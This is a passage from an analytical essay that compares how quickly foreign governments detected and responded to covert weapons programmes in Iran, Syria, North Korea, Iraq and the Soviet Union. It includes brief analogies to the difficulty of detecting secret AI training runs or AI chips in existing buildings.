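Waiting was reasonable, but it used up warning time, because Iran kept building while the United States, Britain and France collected evidence against it. Waiting also depended on Iran not realising that they were watching.

The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed the Fordow plant on 25 September 2009, a day after their governments briefed the IAEA. American leaders had asked over the summer for a finished briefing by the third week of September, according to the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*. Before the three governments briefed the agency, Iran sent it a short, vague letter about a new pilot plant. American officials believed Iran had learned that others knew about the plant. They would not say whether they would have gone public that week if Iran had not found out.

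Inspectors reached Fordow a month later and found construction at an advanced stage. American intelligence had estimated that Iran could not start enriching there before 2010. The Security Council added more sanctions in June 2010, but Iran finished the plant and by January 2012 was enriching uranium to 20% there. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton complained that Iran had declared the plant only after "three years of covert construction" (Porter, *Clinton Revives Dubious Charge of Covert Iranian Nuclear Site*). Enrichment at Fordow stopped under the 2015 deal and later resumed. The IAEA reported that by June 2025 Iran was producing uranium enriched to 60% there.

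### Isfahan: a declared plant that inspectors cannot find

On 12 June 2025, hours after the IAEA's board found it in breach of its obligations, Iran announced a third enrichment site. It wrote to the IAEA that it "intends to establish" a plant at Isfahan. The Week's *Iran announces new nuclear enrichment site after UN watchdog censure* (2025) reports that Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, described the site as already built. Iran International reported him as saying that work to install machines had begun. If both statements were true, Iran had prepared the hall before telling anyone. Iran had stopped applying the stricter reporting rule in February 2021.

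The IAEA arranged to inspect the plant the next day, but Israel began bombing that morning. Grossi said in March 2026 that the plant was underground and that the agency did not know whether it was "simply an empty hall", had concrete bases ready for centrifuges, or already contained some machines, according to Dawn.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* concluded that Iran meant to put the plant inside the tunnel complex at Isfahan, and diplomats told Reuters they thought so too. The IAEA has not been able to confirm this. In February 2026 the agency offered to look at the plant's design documents in Tehran if Iran would not let inspectors into the site. Seventeen months after the declaration, it had seen neither the documents nor the plant.

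Iran says the plant was attacked, but nobody outside the country has confirmed that. The bombs may have hit an empty hall or missed the plant, so the one day between the declaration and the bombing is not a useful measure of response lag.

Iran has said publicly what its Isfahan plant is for, but inspectors don't know exactly where it is or whether it is running. This is almost the reverse of Fordow in 2006, when the CIA knew the site's location but not its purpose. One satellite image or one letter may be enough to reveal that a site exists, but learning what happens inside requires access or a very good intelligence source, and either can disappear.

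Another tunnel complex, Pickaxe Mountain near Natanz, presents a similar problem. American and Israeli intelligence have watched it for years, according to Ynet's *Israel believes Iran moved thousands of centrifuges to deeply buried mountain tunnels*. Israeli intelligence believes Iran moved thousands of centrifuges there in autumn 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says*. The public heard about this in July 2026, about nine months after the supposed move. Even if the report is right, the centrifuges could be in storage.

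### How long discovery and response took

The detection lags for Natanz and Fordow depend on which dates one accepts. The lag for Isfahan can't be calculated because the start of construction is unknown and governments have not disclosed when they first knew of the site.

| Interval | Natanz | Fordow |
|---|---|---|
| Construction to first suspicion | 1–2 years from a 2000 start; under 1 year from 2001 | Under 1 year from a 2006 start |
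| Construction to high confidence | Undisclosed | About 2–3 years |
| First suspicion to public exposure | About 8 months | About 3 years |
| Public exposure to the next UN sanctions | 4 years 4 months | About 9 months |
| Public exposure to the 2015 deal's limits taking effect | 13 years 5 months | 6 years 4 months |

If Iran's 2008 date for Fordow is right, the CIA became suspicious of the mountain before the plant existed and reached high confidence within about a year of the start of construction.

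The response lag for Natanz was about five years from the first American suspicions to the first UN sanctions, including the months when the knowledge was secret. The October 2003 suspension came less than two years after the first suspicions and halted the work for a time, which the sanctions never did. For Fordow, the 2010 sanctions came about four years after the first suspicion and a little over a year after suspicion became high confidence.

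Sanctions came faster after Fordow's exposure than after Natanz's, partly because the Security Council had already argued over Natanz. When Natanz was exposed in 2002, the Council had passed no resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, and the United States was preparing to invade Iraq. By 2009 the Council had passed five, including a legal demand that Fordow plainly violated.

### Did discovery come in time?

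Natanz and Fordow were arguably both discovered in time, because neither was making bomb material when it was exposed. Iranian exiles revealed Natanz about ten months before its pilot plant was due to start. When Fordow was exposed, American officials thought Iran was at least a few months from being able to run the centrifuges there. They called both discoveries setbacks for Iran's weapons programme because Iran had to open the plants to inspection.

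Iran finished its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow even though both had been detected. By June 2025 both sites were producing uranium enriched to 60%, which David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security considers usable in a bomb. No government permanently stopped either plant before it could make dangerous material.

If Iran had started enriching uranium for a bomb at Fordow in January 2010, it would have had enough by January 2011 on the American estimate of about one bomb's worth a year, or by January 2012 on Iran Watch's figure of two years. The first limits that actually stopped enrichment at Fordow took effect in January 2016, so the warning margin would have been minus four or five years. Governments that saw Iran racing for a bomb would surely have acted faster, perhaps by force, but ordinary diplomacy took far longer to stop enrichment than the plant would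 have needed to produce a bomb's worth of uranium.

Exposure still turned two possible sneak-out sites into declared plants, where inspectors could measure the uranium and would probably notice an attempt to make weapons-grade material. That protection lasted only as long as Iran let the inspectors in, and it depended on Iran choosing not to race for a bomb while they were there.

The record is also biased towards successful detection, because it includes only plants that somebody found. Finding two plants before they started production does not establish how likely a third would be to escape notice.

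The United States, Britain and France could spend three years confirming that Fordow was an enrichment plant because Iran needed at least that long to build it. A secret training run in an existing data centre might take only months, which would not give governments time to reach the same standard of proof.

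## Syria and North Korea: one reactor bombed within months, one programme discovered and not stopped

Israel bombed a secret reactor in Syria six months after learning what it was, a faster response than Iran's plants at Natanz and Fordow met. American satellites spotted North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon in the early 1980s, but the country still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The Syrian and North Korean reactors had nearly the same design. Both used gas for cooling and graphite to slow the neutrons, and could make plutonium from natural uranium, without an enrichment plant. The different outcomes therefore had more to do with timing and politics than with technology.

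### Six years to identify al-Kibar

Syria started building its reactor in about 2001 at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert near the Euphrates. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria’s Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes how American intelligence found it. Officials had noticed contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrians, which they later traced back to about 1997. By 2003 they thought the contacts probably involved nuclear work, but they did not know what the two countries were building or where.

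In 2005 US intelligence agencies received indications of a joint Syrian and North Korean project in the Deir ez-Zor region, and a search of satellite images found a large unidentified building. Its outer shell was already complete, and nothing visible from above identified it as a reactor. Michael Hayden, CIA director in 2007, dates the discovery to 2004 in Ynet's *Ex-CIA director*. He says analysts labelled the site "enigmatic" and that it looked like a Walmart from the air.

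Makovsky (2012), who interviewed about two dozen Israeli and American officials for *The Silent Strike*, reports that Israel noticed possible nuclear activity in Syria only toward the end of 2006. In early March 2007, agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, copied about three dozen photographs from the computer of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. The photographs showed the inside of the building, including parts of a reactor much like the one at Yongbyon.

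| What foreign governments knew | When | Time since construction began |
|---|---|---|
| Syria and North Korea were probably cooperating on something nuclear | 2003 | About 2 years |
| A suspicious building stood near the Euphrates | 2004–2006 | 3–5 years |
| The building contained a reactor | March 2007 | About 6 years |

If detection means knowing that the building was a reactor, detection took about six years, nearly the whole construction period. As at Fordow, satellite images revealed the site well before anyone could prove its purpose.

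### Six months from the photographs to the strike

The Mossad's director, Meir Dagan, showed the photographs to Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, on 8 March and took them to Washington in April. President George W. Bush, who had invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist, told his intelligence chiefs to be sure about the reactor and to keep it secret. Hayden found the two orders hard to reconcile, because checking the evidence meant showing it to more people.

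CIA analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts in the photographs to satellite images of the building. They suspected that someone had altered the writing on a truck in one picture, but judged the rest authentic. Hayden gave the evidence to a "red team" of analysts who were new to the case and had to argue that the building was not a reactor. They concluded that it could only be a reactor or a fake one.

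American agencies concluded with high confidence that Syria was building a reactor, but had low confidence that it was for weapons. Officials still believed it was for weapons, because it had no power lines and was poorly suited to research. They rated their confidence low because they had not found a plant for separating the plutonium or any work on a warhead.

The rating still affected the decision. Bush told Olmert he could not justify attacking another country unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons programme. On 12 July he decided instead to send Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, an ultimatum to dismantle the reactor under the supervision of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) attributes Bush's caution to the damage the Iraq war had done to relations between policymakers and intelligence agencies.

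Olmert objected when Bush called him the next day, and Israel prepared to attack alone. On 5 September, its security cabinet voted for a strike. Eight aircraft took off that night and destroyed the reactor shortly after midnight.

The response lag was 182 days, from Olmert's briefing on 8 March to the strike on 6 September. Israel took about six weeks to tell the Americans. The Americans then spent roughly two months on checks and almost another month deciding against a strike. Israel spent the last eight weeks debating and preparing its own attack.

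### How much time was left

By early August 2007 Syria had finished the pipeline and pump house that would supply the reactor with cooling water. American officials expected no further visible construction. They thought Syria could start the reactor at any time, although it would probably need weeks or months of testing first.

The warning margin depends on what counts as finishing. If it means producing enough plutonium for a bomb, the strike came at least a year before Syria could have finished. American officials judged the Syrian reactor similar in size to the one at Yongbyon. *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010), by Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory Los Alamos, reports that the Yongbyon reactor could make about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. At that rate Syria could not have had enough before the autumn of 2008,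 and it would still have had to separate the plutonium from the used fuel.

Israel had an earlier deadline, because bombing the reactor once it was fuelled and running could spread radioactive material into the Euphrates, according to a book review from the Hudson Institute. Israel met that deadline by at most a few months, and possibly by only days.

Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, disputed the deadline. He argued that a careful strike soon after the reactor started would not contaminate the river, and he wanted more time to prepare for Syrian retaliation. Olmert persuaded the cabinet otherwise. If Barak was right, Israel could have struck later than it did.

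### Why Israel and the United States did not go to the inspectors first

Neither government reported the reactor to the IAEA before the strike. Israeli officials feared that Assad would stall until the reactor was running, and that they would lose the advantage of surprise if they tried diplomacy. Elliott Abrams, one of Bush's deputy national security advisers, asked what would stop Assad from putting a kindergarten or anti-aircraft weapons near the site once he knew that others had found it.

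Yukiya Amano, who then headed the IAEA, said in 2011 that the case "should have been reported to the IAEA" instead, according to Arab News. His agency's record suggests that it would have responded slowly. It judged in May 2011 that the destroyed building had "very likely" been a reactor (IAEA, 2012). Its board referred Syria to the Security Council on 9 June 2011, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That was three years and nine months after the strike, long enough for a working reactor to make about three bombs' worth of plutonium.

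The comparison is a little unfair to the agency, because Syria demolished and buried the ruins within weeks of the strike, leaving inspectors much less to examine than they would have had in 2007. An intact building and three dozen photographs would have made a stronger case, but Assad could still have kept the inspectors out while his engineers finished the reactor.

The IAEA also had limited powers in Syria, which had not brought an Additional Protocol into force. Under this kind of agreement, a country lets inspectors look more widely for undeclared sites. The European Union was still urging Syria to bring one into force in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026), nineteen years after the strike. Baker found no known major failure of inspections under these agreements, but also only a few known attempts to evade them.

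### Why Israel could act so quickly

Israel needed to destroy only one building, because Syria had no other known way of making plutonium. The site was remote, so Israeli planners expected few civilian deaths, although the strike killed at least ten workers. The reactor held no fuel, so bombing it could not scatter a radioactive core.

Israel also did not need anyone's permission. Olmert had told Bush in June that Israel would attack if the United States did not. American officials later said that Israel had neither sought nor received a "green light" from them. Bush preferred an ultimatum, which delayed the response but could not prevent it.

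Israel also bet that Assad would not retaliate. CIA analysts thought he would go to war to avoid looking weak, while Dagan and psychologists advising the Israeli military thought he would stay quiet if Israel did not humiliate him in public. Assad did not retaliate, and Israel did not publicly take responsibility for the strike until March 2018, according to Mosaic's *Lessons for the U.S. from Israel’s 2007 Bombing* (2018). If the CIA analysts had been right, the same six-month response might have started a regional war.

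The strike succeeded even though foreign governments had not found the rest of the programme. At the 2008 briefing a reporter asked where Syria would have obtained uranium for the reactor, and the officials had nothing they could share. In July 2026 the government that had replaced Assad's told the IAEA about an undeclared site. Inspectors found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal there, including 55 tons in fuel rods, and confirmed that Syria had made the reactor's fuel itself (Murphy 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*).

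The agency also linked another location to "planned reprocessing activities", according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The absence of reprocessing had kept American confidence low. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that the reactor's design was very efficient for making weapons material, but that "intentions cannot be judged" (Liechtenstein, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026).

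Inspectors did not see the uranium until almost nineteen years after the strike. That mattered little because Syria had no reactor to put it in. A second hidden reactor would have made the bombing of al-Kibar much less decisive.

### North Korea: the reactor everyone knew about

American satellites photographed the Yongbyon reactor while North Korea was building it in the early 1980s, and it began running in 1986. North Korea had promised not to make nuclear weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. Having a reactor broke no rule, but the treaty required an inspection agreement, which North Korea delayed. According to the IAEA, the agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992, so for about six years other governments knew of a working reactor that inspectors could not check.

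The IAEA found a discrepancy soon after inspections began. North Korea's first declaration, submitted on 4 May 1992, listed some plutonium it had separated from used fuel. Separation leaves liquid waste whose composition should match that of the plutonium, but the agency's samples did not match. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* says this suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared.

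The United States then gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared structures of a type normally used to store nuclear waste. Samples from them could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had actually made. North Korea refused access, saying the buildings were military, according to a history on a United Nations website. On 25 February 1993, less than ten months after the first declaration, the IAEA's board backed a formal demand for a special inspection.

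North Korea announced on 12 March that it was leaving the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group. The inspectors had done their job, but they could not force their way in.

The crisis became more dangerous in the spring of 1994, when North Korea unloaded used fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs. The Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon but feared a war in which North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul. Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June, and the two governments signed the Agreed Framework that October.

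North Korea agreed to shut down the reactor, leave the used fuel in monitored storage and stop building two larger reactors. In return, an American-led group would supply fuel oil and build two power reactors less suited to making bomb material.

In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea over evidence that it was secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the treaty the following month and restarted the reactor. It also separated plutonium from the stored fuel, whose exact location foreign inspectors had known for eight years. According to Hecker, it used this plutonium in its first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006.

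### What the 1994 freeze bought

The freeze did not prevent a bomb, but it probably kept North Korea's arsenal much smaller for years. At Hecker's rate of one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, the small reactor could have made about eight bombs' worth between 1994 and 2002.

The two unfinished reactors would have made far more plutonium. The smaller was designed to produce 50 megawatts of electricity, ten times as much as the working reactor, and was close to completion in the mid-1990s. If plutonium output rose in proportion, it could have made about ten bombs' worth a year. The other was designed for 200 megawatts. North Korea abandoned both under the deal, and when Hecker visited in 2010, cranes were dismantling the 50-megawatt reactor.

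Hecker estimated in 2010 that North Korea had 24 to 42 kg of plutonium, enough for four to eight simple bombs. Without the freeze, the 50-megawatt reactor might have produced that much in a year. But North Korea might have failed to finish the reactor or run it reliably, so that output is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

Critics of the deal can point out that the freeze covered the plutonium plants that inspectors could watch but left enrichment open as a second route to the bomb. Hecker believes North Korea began enrichment work in the 1970s or 1980s and accelerated it in the 1990s through dealings with A.Q. Khan, who sold Pakistani centrifuge technology abroad.

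The two sides disagree about whether that second route justified confronting North Korea in 2002 at the risk of losing the freeze. North Korea tested a plutonium bomb four years after the confrontation, and outsiders first saw a North Korean centrifuge plant eight years after it. With hindsight, the collapse of the deal reopened the faster route to a bomb. American officials in 2002 could not have known that, and there may have been earlier centrifuge plants that nobody has found.

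### Why early knowledge did not stop the bomb

The conditions that made the Syrian strike attractive did not last long in North Korea. The reactor was already running when the inspectors arrived, and North Korea had separated some plutonium that they could not account for. Bombing Yongbyon might have missed that material. The United States had the aircraft to destroy the site, but South Korea would have suffered much of the retaliation, so Washington could not treat an attack as its own decision, as Israel had.

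The timing of a strike was also a problem. In the 1980s, it would have hit a small reactor with a possible civilian use. By the time there was strong evidence of undeclared plutonium, the reactor had been running for six years. Makovsky reports that Ariel Levite, of the Carnegie Endowment, summed up American policy toward North Korea and Pakistan as "too early, too early—oops—too late".

Diplomacy carried less risk of war, but it worked only while both governments kept to the deal. By 2010, North Korea had tested two bombs, and Hecker thought a military attack was "out of the question" and tighter sanctions were a dead end. He recommended negotiation, which by then could at best limit or reverse the programme.

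| | Syria's reactor | North Korea's plutonium programme |
|---|---|---|
| Construction begins | About 2001 | About 1980 |
| Foreign governments identify the reactor | March 2007 | Early 1980s |
| Strongest response | Bombing, 6 September 2007 | Freeze, 1994–2002 |
| First nuclear test | None | 9 October 2006 |
| Warning margin | At least a year before the first bomb's worth of plutonium | None, because no response stopped the programme |

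North Korea's reactor had a far shorter detection lag than Syria's, yet only Syria's programme ended. Early detection creates a warning margin only if someone is willing and able to use the time.

The freeze was effective while it lasted, and the years of delay were worth having. But the used fuel stayed in North Korea, so much of the bomb material remained within the government's reach.

### Two thousand centrifuges in a known building

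On 12 November 2010 North Korean officials showed Hecker and two Stanford colleagues, John Lewis and Robert Carlin, around part of Yongbyon. Hecker had asked to see the enrichment technology that North Korea had announced the year before. He expected a few small groups of centrifuges, but from a second-floor window he saw more than a thousand, lined up in two long halls. In *What I Found in North Korea* (2010) he wrote that the sight "stunned" him.

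The chief process engineer told the visitors that the plant had 2,000 centrifuges and could do 8,000 SWU of enrichment a year. That is four SWU per machine, more than four times the output estimated earlier for Iran's first-generation centrifuges. The control room was far more modern than anything Hecker had seen elsewhere at Yongbyon.

The officials said the plant made low-enriched uranium for a small power reactor under construction nearby. Hecker calculated that North Korea could reconfigure the plant to make up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. At that rate, producing a significant quantity from natural uranium would take about eight months.

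The building had housed the plant that made metal fuel rods for the old reactor, and Hecker had visited it in February 2008 to check that North Korea was disabling the equipment. *NORK Enrichment Facility* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) includes a photograph of a machine shop there, empty after workers had removed the lathes. North Korea expelled the inspectors and an American technical team in April 2009. North Korean engineers said they began work on the centrifuge plant that same month and finished a few days before Hecker returned.

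If so, they had stripped out and rebuilt the interior and installed 2,000 centrifuges in about nineteen months. Hecker could not confirm that the machines were running. Getting so many to work together usually takes much longer, but he thought North Korea had either done it or soon would.

North Korea took nineteen months to fit out the building, but much longer to develop the technology. Hecker noted that Iran had needed about twenty years to buy, build and operate centrifuges on this scale. North Korea must have spent years learning to make or obtain the machines, and it may have tested them somewhere else first. Most of this preparation happened out of sight, and relatively little was left to do when work on the building started.

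North Korea rebuilt the inside of an existing factory to house the plant, and foreign analysts did not notice for more than a year and a half, even though the factory was in the middle of one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world. They noticed the new power reactor within about three months. North Korea said it had started building that reactor on 31 July 2010, and satellite images showed the large pit dug for it before Hecker's visit in November. Other governments might have the same difficulty detecting AI chips if a state installed them in a building it already had.

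North Korea had given some warning. In April 2009 it announced that it would make its own reactor fuel, and in September it told the UN Security Council that its enrichment experiments had succeeded. Hecker's hosts told him, "No one believed us, including you, Dr. Hecker." He had believed the enrichment programme existed but, like most analysts, had greatly underestimated its size.

The detection lag ended only because North Korea chose to invite visitors. Hecker worried most that North Korea might have another plant elsewhere, as large or larger, set up to make uranium for bombs. He had realised from seeing the building at Yongbyon how hard such a plant would be to find.

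## Iraq before 1991 and the Soviet programmes: work that went unseen for years

North Korea installed its centrifuges in a building that Hecker had walked through two years earlier. Iraq had similarly developed a way of enriching uranium in the 1980s at a research centre that IAEA inspectors visited regularly.

### Enrichment beside inspected reactors

The inspectors went to the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre near Baghdad twice a year, according to Thome (1992), a former member of the agency's Iraq team. They checked two research reactors and their fuel. Israel had bombed a third, the French-supplied Osirak reactor, in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start. Later that year Iraq decided to enrich uranium in secret. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who headed the programme, afterwards told inspectors that it could not have gone ahead without the Israeli attack (Albright, 1997, *Iraq's Programs to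 Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*). If he was right, destroying the reactor led Iraq to pursue a bomb by a method that was harder to detect.

Iraq enriched uranium mainly by electromagnetic separation. A magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and because the lighter isotope curves more tightly, the two isotopes land in different collectors. The United States enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb this way and gave the method up soon after the war. The process is slow and needs a lot of electricity and labour. But the basic science had been published openly, and the main equipment was not on international export-control lists.

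Foreign governments suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb. A British minister told Parliament in April 1991 that Britain had raised its concerns with the IAEA several times before the war (Hansard, 1991). Most experts thought Iraq was using centrifuges, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. Iraq was developing centrifuges, but its electromagnetic programme was further along. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* says that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union believed any country would use such an outdated technology. Intelligence agencies also assumed that they would detect such a large project, which needed so much electricity, early on.

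David Kay, who led several of the first inspections after the war, told the US Senate that about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers had taken part in Iraq's nuclear programme. Much of the research took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. IAEA inspectors checked what a country declared, so they could visit Tuwaitha for years without entering those buildings.

Despite that effort, Iraq produced very little enriched uranium. In 1987 it hired a Yugoslav company to put up the buildings for a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, which was to hold 90 separators. By January 1991 it had installed eight. In their best month they produced about 150 grams of uranium enriched to 4%, roughly a twentieth of what the design called for. Albright estimates that the whole electromagnetic programme produced about 1,300 grams of low-enriched uranium and virtually no highly enriched uranium.

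### What it took to find the programme

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. In April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted ceasefire terms that required Iraq to declare its nuclear materials and facilities and let inspectors go anywhere. Iraq's declaration that month left out Tarmiya and the rest of the secret programme, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*.

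The new inspections began on 15 May. The first inspectors to see Tarmiya reported that it was a chemical plant with nothing nuclear about it, one of their colleagues recalled in an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory. A veteran of the Manhattan Project then studied their photographs. According to FAS, Iraq had been moving large saucer-shaped objects at the site, and the photographs helped to identify these as parts of electromagnetic separators.

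The second inspection team tracked the equipment to military camps, where guards refused to let the inspectors in. They photographed a convoy leaving by a back entrance while Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. According to the IAEA, the team concluded that Iraq had been running an undeclared electromagnetic enrichment programme. On 7 July Iraq submitted a fuller declaration.

Inspectors with nearly unlimited access uncovered in under eight weeks what the old system had missed for almost ten years, but they did not find everything. Defectors identified Iraq's centrifuge development centre at Rashdiya in 1991, but Iraq denied its importance until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, the general who had supervised the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents.

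The discovery made Iraq look closer to a bomb than it probably was. UN inspectors at first estimated that electromagnetic separation had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for one to three bombs. Albright later studied Iraq's monthly production reports and concluded that the Tarmiya plant could not have produced its first 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium, Iraq's target, before 1992 if it started with low-enriched uranium, or before mid-1993 with natural uranium. He thought the likely dates were at least a year or two later.

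### The crash plan of August 1990

Kamel's defection also exposed a much faster plan. France and the Soviet Union had supplied Iraq's research reactors with highly enriched uranium fuel, which the IAEA counted at its inspections. In mid-August 1990, about two weeks after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered their scientists to make a bomb from that fuel within six months.

Albright reports that the 175 fuel elements contained 39.5 kg of uranium, enriched to about 84% on average. That is about 33 kg of uranium-235, or 1.3 significant quantities. Iraq therefore already had enough material for one bomb, and the final stage was to extract the uranium from the fuel and make it into a weapon.

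The Middle East Policy Council says Iraq intended to divert the fuel after the IAEA's routine inspection in November 1990 and then surprise the world with a finished bomb. That inspection found no breach, according to the London Review of Books (1991). Inspections took place twice a year, so the next would have been due around May 1991, although the agency aimed to detect diversion of fresh highly enriched uranium within one month. The fresh fuel held about 11 kg of uranium-235, less than half a significant quantity, which may help explain why inspectors didn't come more often.

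Here is how the plan compared with the dates Iraq could realistically have met. The dates for the next inspection and the last two steps assume the war had not happened.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Order to build a bomb | Mid-August 1990 |
| Routine inspection | November 1990 |
| Bomb due, according to Albright | End of February 1991 |
| Last stage of weapon work due, according to the Middle East Policy Council | April 1991 |
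| Next routine inspection | About May 1991 |
| All the uranium extracted, at Iraq's planned rate | About 10 July 1991 |
| Further enrichment of the Soviet-supplied uranium finished | October 1991 to January 1992 |

Iraq would have had its bomb before the inspectors returned if it had met either of the two deadlines. Its plan is the closest known case of a state planning to rush to a bomb between inspections. The timing may be partly coincidental, since the six-month deadline probably had more to do with the threat of war over Kuwait than with the inspection schedule.

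Iraq fell behind at almost every step. Its engineers spent five months converting a building at Tuwaitha to extract the uranium. They finished on the eve of the coalition bombing, which began on 17 January 1991, and by then had only cut the ends off one fuel element. They planned to process one element a day, so all 175 would have taken almost six months. They intended to start with the 107 fresh or lightly used elements, which held about 26 kg of uranium and were easier to handle. They would have finished those in early May, about when the inspectors were due.

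Iraq also wanted to enrich the Soviet-supplied uranium further, using 49 centrifuges. The trade embargo imposed after the invasion cut off parts and tools, and only about 20 of Iraq's 50 rotors, the tubes that spin inside centrifuges, were usable. Iraqi scientists studied whether they could use the uranium without enriching it further. But the weapon design was also unfinished, and a first device would have been too large for Iraq's missiles.

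The bombing destroyed the extraction building before Iraq had recovered any uranium. Inspectors later accounted for all the fuel and removed it from the country. They concluded that Iraq could not have met the six-month deadline. Several thought Iraq could have finished a device by the end of 1991, perhaps as early as the middle of the year. *Iraq's Reconstitution of Its Nuclear Weapons Program* (Albright and Hamza, 1998) gives a similar range of a few months to a year from January 1991. Khidhir Hamza had been a senior scientist in the Iraqi programme.

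If Iraq had met its deadline, the bomb would have been finished one to three months before a routine inspection in May found the fuel missing. With the delays that inspectors later estimated, the bomb would have been finished up to about seven months after that inspection, and a coalition army was already nearby. A plan to finish between two inspections leaves little room for delay, and Iraq's depended on several pieces of equipment it had never operated.

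The bombing stopped the crash plan more than four years before any foreign government is known to have learned of it. This was largely luck, because the coalition had gone to war over Kuwait.

### The Additional Protocol

The Iraqi case pushed governments to strengthen the IAEA's inspections. In *Timeline Iraq* (2004), Jacques Baute, who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, blames the old system's failure on a general assumption that countries which had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty would keep their word. He argues that inspectors have to look for signs of deception as well as check declarations.

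The result was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which Syria had still not brought into force in 2026. A country that accepts it must tell the IAEA much more about its nuclear work and let inspectors into any building on a declared nuclear site, with as little as two hours' notice if they are already at the site. Inspections in Iraq had also shown the value of swipe samples, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and look for microscopic particles of nuclear material.

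Baute believes that Iraq could not have done most of its secret work at Tuwaitha if inspectors had held these powers. That is persuasive for buildings a short walk from the reactors, but Tarmiya was a separate site with no declared nuclear material. Inspectors would still have needed a reason to go there, such as a tip from an intelligence agency.

Before the Additional Protocol, the IAEA could already demand a "special inspection" of a suspicious place. Robert Kelley, who inspected Iraq for the IAEA, argues in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that the agency has in effect lost this right by almost never using it. He counts only two minor exceptions, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Such a demand amounts to an accusation and can start a crisis. Visits under the Protocol are more routine, so inspectors can ask for one with less political risk, but countries choose whether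 to accept the Protocol.

The Protocol is also better suited to detecting Iraq's secret buildings than its crash plan, which was to take declared fuel from a known site between two counts. More frequent counts, or cameras and seals on the fuel, would have done more than the Protocol to shorten the detection lag for that plan.

### The Soviet bomb: detected within days, years ahead of the forecast

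The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days later an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska to sample the air for radioactive particles, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. The samples revealed the test, and the White House announced it on 23 September. The Soviet government had not known that the United States could detect a nuclear explosion this way, History News Network reports.

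The United States detected the Soviet test less than four weeks after it happened, but that was too late to prevent a Soviet bomb. Air sampling can detect an explosion but not the years of work before it, so the United States depended on forecasts for warning.

In July 1948 American intelligence analysts put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. According to a CIA history, a report repeated both dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. The analysts had expected the Soviet Union to need about five years from July 1948, but it needed only fourteen months. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the forecast had been off by only "a few months", which is roughly true of the earliest date but not of the most probable one.

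Other predictions were much less accurate. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* reports that General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet Union to need twenty years to build a bomb, and that President Harry Truman thought it would never match the American achievement. CIA analysts called a ten-year estimate of Soviet production "at best educated guesswork".

The analysts had some good information, but it misled them. According to the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, they had learned that the Soviet leadership was seriously worried about slow progress in the summer of 1947. They also had firm evidence that the Soviet Union was starting to produce heavy water, which some reactors use to make plutonium. In one estimate in the National Security Archive's collection, analysts reasoned that if the Soviet Union used only heavy-water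 reactors, it could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. But the Soviet Union made the plutonium for its first bomb in a graphite reactor. As later happened with Iraq, the analysts had evidence of one route to a bomb while the country was further along on another.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons for much longer. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspectors. Soon afterwards it greatly expanded its programme. Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation set up in 1973–74 that was officially part of the civilian pharmaceutical industry. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people at its height.

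The first strong public evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from an accident in April 1979, when an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory and said so publicly in 1980. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, which can spread anthrax, and some respected Western scientists found this explanation plausible.

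The dispute lasted until researchers could visit Sverdlovsk. An American team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier thought the meat story credible, went there in 1992 and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory. The team published its results in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak.

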